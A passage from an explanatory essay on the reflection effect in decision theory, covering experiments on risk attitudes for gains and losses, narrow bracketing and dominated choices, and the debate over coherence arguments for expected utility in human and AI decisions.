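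The students chose between a gamble and a sure amount equal to its expected value, at seven stakes from $3 to $100. One group faced an 80% chance of a gain, another a 20% chance of a gain, and two more faced the same chances of a loss. In all four groups, most people took the gamble at the smallest stakes and the sure amount at the largest.

This differs from Markowitz's informal survey, in which people were cautious about small losses and bold about large ones. It also conflicts with the simple rule that people seek risk when they face losses. Only eight students had earned enough to face an 80% chance of losing $100, and five of them preferred to lose $80 for certain. The other three took the gamble, compared with one of the 21 who faced an 80% chance of winning $100, so people were still more willing to gamble over the loss than over the gain.

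Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre found that, at every stake, more people gambled on a likely loss than on a likely gain. At $13, for example, 29% gambled on the gain and more than 70% on the loss. For unlikely gains and losses, they found no significant reflection in either direction, although the fourfold pattern predicts more gambling on the gains.

They explained these results by separating two changes that reflection makes to a gamble. It replaces gains with losses, and it also makes the bad outcome more likely. If a gamble offers an 80% chance of a gain, reflecting it raises the chance of the bad outcome from 20%, when that outcome is winning nothing, to 80%, when it is the loss.

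Comparing the four groups gave an estimate of each change's effect. Replacing gains with losses increased risk-taking, and raising the chance of the bad outcome from 20% to 80% increased it by a similar amount. Reflecting a likely gain makes both of these changes, so both encourage gambling. Reflecting an unlikely gain lowers the chance of the bad outcome from 80% to 20%, which offsets the effect of facing a loss. This accounts for strong reflection at high probabilities and almost none at low ones, a pattern broadly similar to the one in the 19-country replication.

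The main weakness is the small sample. Students who had earned less in the quiz could not take part in the choices with the largest losses, and the statistical estimates use only the 14 students in the loss groups who made choices at all seven stakes. The finding that people become cautious about large losses also comes from stakes of $100, far below the month's income in the 1979 problems.

### Choosing and pricing

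Researchers can ask people to choose between a gamble and a sure amount, or to state the sure amount they value as much as the gamble (their certainty equivalent). If people had stable preferences, both methods would produce the same result. Oliver reports that Harbaugh, Krause and Vesterlund found a strong fourfold pattern when people priced gambles for real money, but none when they chose between each gamble and its expected value.

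Oliver's own experiments with money used pricing. In one, 60 postgraduates imagined being the plaintiff or the defendant in a £20,000 lawsuit and stated the settlement they would accept or offer. When the plaintiff had a 90% chance of winning, 84% of those with a clear attitude to risk in both roles were cautious as plaintiffs and bold as defendants. With a 10% chance, the opposite combination was the most common, at 47%. In a second experiment, about investments, reflection appeared for 90% chances of gaining or losing £100, £10,000 or £1 million, but for 10% chances the predicted pattern appeared only at £100.

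Oliver then replaced money with months of life. In the gain version, participants imagined having an illness that would kill them within days, and a treatment offered a chance of living longer. In the loss version, they expected to live for a given number of months and could lose them all. The same 60 people valued the treatments in one session and chose between each treatment and a guaranteed number of months in another, with the sessions a few weeks apart. The table gives the results for 90% chances.

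| Months at stake | Averse for gains, seeking for losses: valuation | Averse for gains, seeking for losses: choice | Averse for both: valuation | Averse for both: choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 76% | 40% | 5% | 28% |
| 180 | 61% | 25% | 16% | 47% |
| 480 | 56% | 20% | 4% | 50% |

Reflection was much less common when people made choices than when they gave valuations. Part of the difference could arise because Oliver excluded anyone whose valuation was exactly risk neutral, while the choice questions didn't allow a neutral answer. But this explains little of the difference, since the valuation figures would still be about 73%, 57% and 50% as shares of all 60 people. In the choice task, reflection remained significant in the predicted direction only for the 36-month treatments.

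One possible explanation is that people who set a price start from the best outcome and adjust too little for its probability, which would make them overvalue unlikely gains. Oliver also suggested that asking people how many months they would give up made the certain loss feel especially painful, which made the gamble more attractive. Either way, some of the reflection in pricing experiments may come from how the question is asked.

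This matters more for the 1992 estimates, which came from certainty equivalents, than for the original effect, because Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 study and the 19-country replication both used choices. Oliver, who also used choice questions, found that reflection can be weak even for likely outcomes when the sure option equals the gamble's expected value.

The effect may also depend on the type of outcome, a question that Babula, Kos and colleagues (2025) examine for other kinds of decision in *Beyond monetary outcomes*. *The Reflection Effect for Higher-Order Risk Preferences* reports that people were risk averse for gains and much more risk-loving for losses. It also reports that they were prudent about gains and imprudent about losses, where prudence means preferring to face an unavoidable extra risk when one is better off rather than worse off.

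## Whether the effect makes an agent incoherent

A person can show the reflection effect in one pair of problems and still obey expected utility theory. Suppose their utility rises with the square root of any gain above their present wealth and falls with the square root of any loss below it. In Problem 3, the sure 3,000 has a utility of about 54.8 and the 80% chance of 4,000 has an expected utility of about 50.6, so they take the sure gain. Problem 3′ turns the gains into losses, so both numbers become negative and the person takes the gamble. These choices are consistent because each final amount of wealth has only one utility, though it would be odd for so many people's utility curves to change shape exactly at their current wealth.

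The same person would have to choose the 3,000 in Problem 4 as well. Expected utility theory's independence axiom, which Kahneman and Tversky call the substitution axiom, requires anyone who prefers one prospect to another to prefer a 25% chance of the first to a 25% chance of the second. More than half of their respondents broke this rule in Problems 3 and 4. That inconsistency comes from the certainty effect and would exist even if nobody faced a loss.

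### Buying high and selling low

Reflection itself makes choices inconsistent when the point where the curvature changes moves with the reference point. In Problems 11 and 12, where the totals include an initial bonus, most people preferred a sure 1,500 to an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000 when the bonus was 1,000, but preferred the lottery when the bonus was 2,000.

Under the median estimates from 1992, the lottery's value depends on the reference point. From a reference point of 1,000, the lottery is an even chance of gaining 1,000. That chance has a decision weight of about 0.421 and is worth a sure gain of 1,000 × 0.421^(1/0.88), or about 374, so the lottery is worth 1,374 in total. From a reference point of 2,000, it is an even chance of losing 1,000, with a decision weight of about 0.454. This is as bad as a sure loss of about 408, so the lottery is worth 1,592.

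A trader could exploit someone whose choices depend on the reference point. Suppose a person has received 2,000 and has to give back 450, which leaves 1,550. While they still judge outcomes from 2,000, the trader offers to swap the 1,550 for a lottery that pays either 1,000 or 2,000 with equal probability, and they accept. The trader then describes the lottery as 1,000 in hand plus an even chance of another 1,000. Once they judge it from 1,000, they sell it to the trader for 1,400, leaving them 150 worse off than when they started. Their preferences over final amounts are circular: they prefer the lottery to 1,550, 1,400 to the lottery, and 1,550 to 1,400.

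The exact prices depend on 25 students' choices, but the cycle requires only a value above 1,500 from one reference point and below 1,500 from the other. The majority choices in Problems 11 and 12 imply both, although different people answered the two problems.

The other assumptions are more demanding. The person must consider each offer alone, without foreseeing the second trade or remembering the 1,550 they gave up. The trader must also be able to shift the person's reference point. If people always judged outcomes relative to what they currently hold, the first trade would fail. Someone who regards the 1,550 as theirs sees the lottery as an even chance of gaining 450 or losing 550, and loss aversion makes them refuse it.

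### Two choices on one page

Tversky and Kahneman had a simpler demonstration in their 1981 article, which doesn't require anyone's reference point to move. They asked 150 students to read two decisions together before answering either:

- Decision (i): A, a sure gain of $240, or B, a 25% chance of gaining $1,000.
- Decision (ii): C, a sure loss of $750, or D, a 75% chance of losing $1,000.

In the first decision 84% chose A, and in the second 87% chose D. The most common combination was A and D, at 73%, while only 3% chose B and C. Yet A and D together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760, while B and C together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750.

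D is B with $1,000 subtracted from both outcomes, and C is a sure $250 with $1,000 subtracted. The second decision is therefore a choice between $250 and B, after a certain loss of $1,000. Someone who chooses A and D in effect sells B for $240 and buys it back for $250.

B and C together offer the same chances as A and D with $10 more in each outcome, which makes A and D a dominated option. The gambles use separate draws, so a lucky person with A and D can still finish ahead of an unlucky person with B and C. Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009) report in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* that 60% of Tversky and Kahneman's participants still chose A and D when the stakes were small but real.

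### The dominance theorem

Making each choice separately, without considering how the choices combine, is called narrow bracketing. Rabin and Weizsäcker proved that it can lead to dominated choices for almost any attitude to risk, including many that don't show the reflection effect.

Their proof uses the risk premium, which is a gamble's expected value minus its certainty equivalent. Take a gamble L and a second gamble M, which is L with a fixed amount *k* added to every outcome. Suppose the person's risk premium is larger for M than for L. Offer them two independent choices:

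1. M, or a sure amount slightly above their certainty equivalent for M.
2. L, or a sure amount slightly below their certainty equivalent for L.

A narrow bracketer takes the sure amount in the first choice and the gamble in the second. The opposite choices would have given them M and the other sure amount. M has the same risk as L, so the two combinations differ only by a fixed sum. Write CE for certainty equivalent. Apart from the tiny adjustments, the opposite choices are better by

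CE(L) + k − CE(M) = premium(M) − premium(L),

because M's expected value is exactly *k* higher than L's. This is positive, so the person's actual combination is dominated. The proof assumes that they can rank all gambles, prefer more money to less, and have a certainty equivalent for each gamble. It doesn't assume that they weight outcomes by their probabilities.

The 1992 estimates illustrate the result. They make B worth about $246 and D about as bad as a sure loss of $588, so the risk premium is only $4 for B and −$162 for D. The formulas slightly favour B over the sure $240, but most students chose the $240. A person who follows the formulas would take a sure $250 over B, and would take D over a sure loss of $590. Choosing B and the sure loss instead would offer the same chances with $160 more in each outcome.

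To be safe from this trap, a narrow bracketer's risk premium for a gamble must stay the same whenever a fixed amount is added to all its outcomes. This property is constant absolute risk aversion. For a risk-averse expected utility maximiser, it requires a utility function equivalent to

u(x) = −e^(−rx), with r > 0.

Under exponential utility, adding *k* to every outcome multiplies all the utilities by the same positive number, e^(−rk), so the ranking of options does not change. Risk neutrality also preserves the ranking, and its risk premium is always zero. Reflection cannot preserve it in every case, because the risk premium is positive for likely gains and negative for likely losses.

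Bernoulli's man, whose utility is the square root of his wealth, doesn't either. If his wealth is 2,500 ducats, his risk premium for an even chance of 0 or 20,000 is 2,500. If both prizes were 20,000 larger, the premium would be only about 790. He obeys expected utility theory in each choice taken alone, yet if he brackets narrowly, a pair of choices can cost him about 1,700 ducats.

An agent can also avoid violating dominance without maximizing expected utility. Monotone additive statistics are ways of valuing gambles that respect dominance and add up across independent gambles. The 2021 paper *Monotone additive statistics* proves that only preferences based on these statistics let people make separate choices about independent risks without violating dominance. Among these preferences, the ones that fit expected utility are those with constant absolute risk aversion.

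Independence of the risks is essential. Rabin and Weizsäcker note that if gambles in different choices can be correlated, a narrow bracketer must be risk neutral to be sure of avoiding dominated combinations of choices. *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk* (2026) extends the problem to people who group some of their choices but not all of them. Such partial grouping generally conflicts with dominance, although broader groups make dominance easier to satisfy.

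### How often people choose the dominated pair

A theorem about possible losses does not show how often people make such choices. Rabin and Weizsäcker repeated the paired choice with 190 people, mostly students, in a London laboratory. For the small-stakes version, they divided the original amounts by 100 and used pounds instead of dollars. They told participants a day in advance that they would receive £22, so that a loss would feel more like losing their own money. Another experiment used a representative sample of Americans and hypothetical dollar amounts.

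| Participants and stakes | Chose A and D when the decisions were separate | Chose A and D when the options were combined |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman, large hypothetical stakes | 73% | 0% |
| London, small real stakes | 28% | 0% |
| London, small hypothetical stakes | 34% | Not tested |
| London, large hypothetical stakes | 54% | Not tested |
| American survey, large hypothetical stakes | 66% | 6% |

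Different people answered the separate and combined versions. The small difference between real and hypothetical payments in London was not statistically significant, but only about 50 people took part in each condition. With real money, about half took the sure gain and two-thirds gambled on the loss. The most common combination, chosen by 40%, was to gamble both times, which is not dominated. Fewer people reflected than in 1981, so fewer chose the dominated combination of the sure gain and the gamble on the loss.

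Someone who chooses A and D can't have considered the total properly, but other combinations give little evidence of how people decided. Ellis and Freeman (2020), in *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, therefore had people choose from overlapping sets of options, divided into parts in different ways, to test whether any consistent preference could explain each person's choices part by part, or only in total. Across three experiments, narrow bracketing best described 73% of participants, and broad bracketing, which considers the total, best described 14%. Rabin and Weizsäcker had estimated that 89% of people in their survey bracketed narrowly, but their model assumed that everyone had the same preferences. Getting similar results from such different methods makes it more credible that narrow bracketing is common.

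### Is reflection to blame, or narrow bracketing?

One defence of the people who chose A and D is that they correct the mistake when they see it. All 86 people who saw Tversky and Kahneman's combined options chose the better one, so they evidently accepted the rule of dominance. The error of those who chose A and D was failing to add up the options.

Combining the options does not always work this well. In another of Rabin and Weizsäcker's survey problems, the dominated combination was an even chance of losing $1,000 or losing nothing, and the better one was an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $100. Even when they saw the combined options, 29% of people chose the dominated one, and Rabin and Weizsäcker had no good explanation. Outside experiments, there is usually no one to combine the options for people. Tversky and Kahneman pointed out that practical problems such as choosing investments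 are too complex for most people to combine without help.

Broad bracketing prevents a dominated total as long as the person prefers better chances of more money, even if they don't follow expected utility theory. For example, someone could add up the options first, then apply the 1992 version of prospect theory to the totals. They would choose B and C, because that version respects dominance, but they would still distort the weights of probabilities. Conversely, Rabin and Weizsäcker conclude that obeying expected utility theory's axioms in each separate choice does not guarantee the kind of rationality people usually associate with the theory.

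The paired choice is therefore evidence against combining reflection with narrow bracketing, not against reflection alone. But reflection would also affect fewer choices under broad bracketing. People always face other risks, to their income, home and health. If they considered all their risks together, those larger ones would largely determine whether they came out ahead or behind, and a modest gamble would rarely count as a pure gain or a pure loss.

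### Gambling to avoid ruin

Opposite attitudes to risk are sometimes good planning. In *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, Chen (2026) models an agent that repeatedly chooses between a safe action and a gamble, and can never recover if its resources fall to zero. The agent is risk neutral about money. It chooses whatever gives the highest total of present and discounted future rewards, which is what "Bellman optimality" means.

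In one growing environment, the safe action adds 1 unit. The gamble has a 65% chance of adding 24 and a 35% chance of losing 30, for an average gain of 5.1. The agent still plays safe when it is within 30 units of ruin, because losing the gamble would ruin it.

In a declining environment, the safe action loses 16 units. The gamble has a 40% chance of gaining 30 and a 60% chance of losing 50, for an average loss of 18. When the agent is within 16 units of ruin, the safe action would ruin it, so it takes the gamble. Ruin is inevitable, but a win delays it.

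Someone who gambles because a sure loss would bankrupt them may therefore be reasoning correctly. But this cannot justify the answers to Problems 11 and 12, because the agent's attitude to risk depends on its actual distance from ruin. Describing the same position differently would not change its choice, and the exchange cycle would not work on it. The gambles in the two environments are also not mirror images of each other. A sure loss of a month's income might have ruined a few respondents to Problem 3′, but surely not the 92% who gambled. Chen does not claim to explain human behaviour, and leaves framing, decision weights and reference points out of the model.

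### The dispute over coherence arguments

The exchange cycle is an example of a coherence argument, which is meant to discredit a set of preferences by showing that they can lead an agent to a result that is worse by its own standards. Some writers use such arguments to support a much stronger claim, that any agent that avoids these losses must act as an expected utility maximiser. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, defends that view as a way to think about good human decisions and advanced AI. The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes it in *There are no coherence theorems*, also with AI in mind.

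Yudkowsky's example closest to the reflection experiments uses the certainty effect. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Suppose a coin toss decides whether they get nothing or get one of the first two options, and a switch, initially set to the certain $1 million, selects which one. Before the toss, they pay a penny to switch to the $5 million gamble. If they win the toss, they pay another penny to switch back, so they have spent two pennies to return to the original setting.

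The trap works only if people see the two stages as one gamble before the toss. The answers to Problem 10 suggest that many don't, since most people ignored the first stage and chose as if they had already reached the second. People who think this way would leave Yudkowsky's switch alone. They avoid losing the pennies, but only because they evaluate the same gamble differently when its description changes.

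Yudkowsky acknowledges that his examples are intuitive arguments, not proofs, and refers readers to theorems for the rigorous argument. Thornley objects that none of the theorems usually cited establishes the conclusion. Under the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent's preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy the axioms of completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. The theorem does not cover dominated strategies. The complete class theorem, on which Yudkowsky relies, does cover them, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

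Completeness requires that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Thornley's counterexample is someone who cannot rank a Fabergé egg against a lost wedding album, even when a dollar is added to the egg. An indifferent person would prefer the egg with the dollar to the album. Someone with such a gap in their preferences might trade the egg and a dollar for the album, then the album for the egg alone, and so lose a dollar. They can avoid this by never choosing an option they consider worse than one they have already turned down. If they know what trades are coming, can plan ahead, and have transitive strict preferences, this policy never requires them to act against a preference.

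A commenter on Thornley's essay replied with a short theorem that an agent that cannot be money-pumped must avoid certain circular preferences. Thornley accepted the theorem but answered that avoiding circular preferences is a much weaker requirement than maximising expected utility. The two largely agreed on the mathematics but still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a serious error or had just left some assumptions unstated.

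Thornley's objection does not help the person in the exchange cycle, because their preferences have no gaps. From each reference point they can rank the lottery against any sure amount, but the rankings form a circle when the reference point moves. Thornley's policy would still stop the loss, because someone who had given up 1,550 would refuse to accept 1,400 later. To follow it, however, they would have to keep a lottery they now value at only 1,374, even though they would prefer the 1,400.
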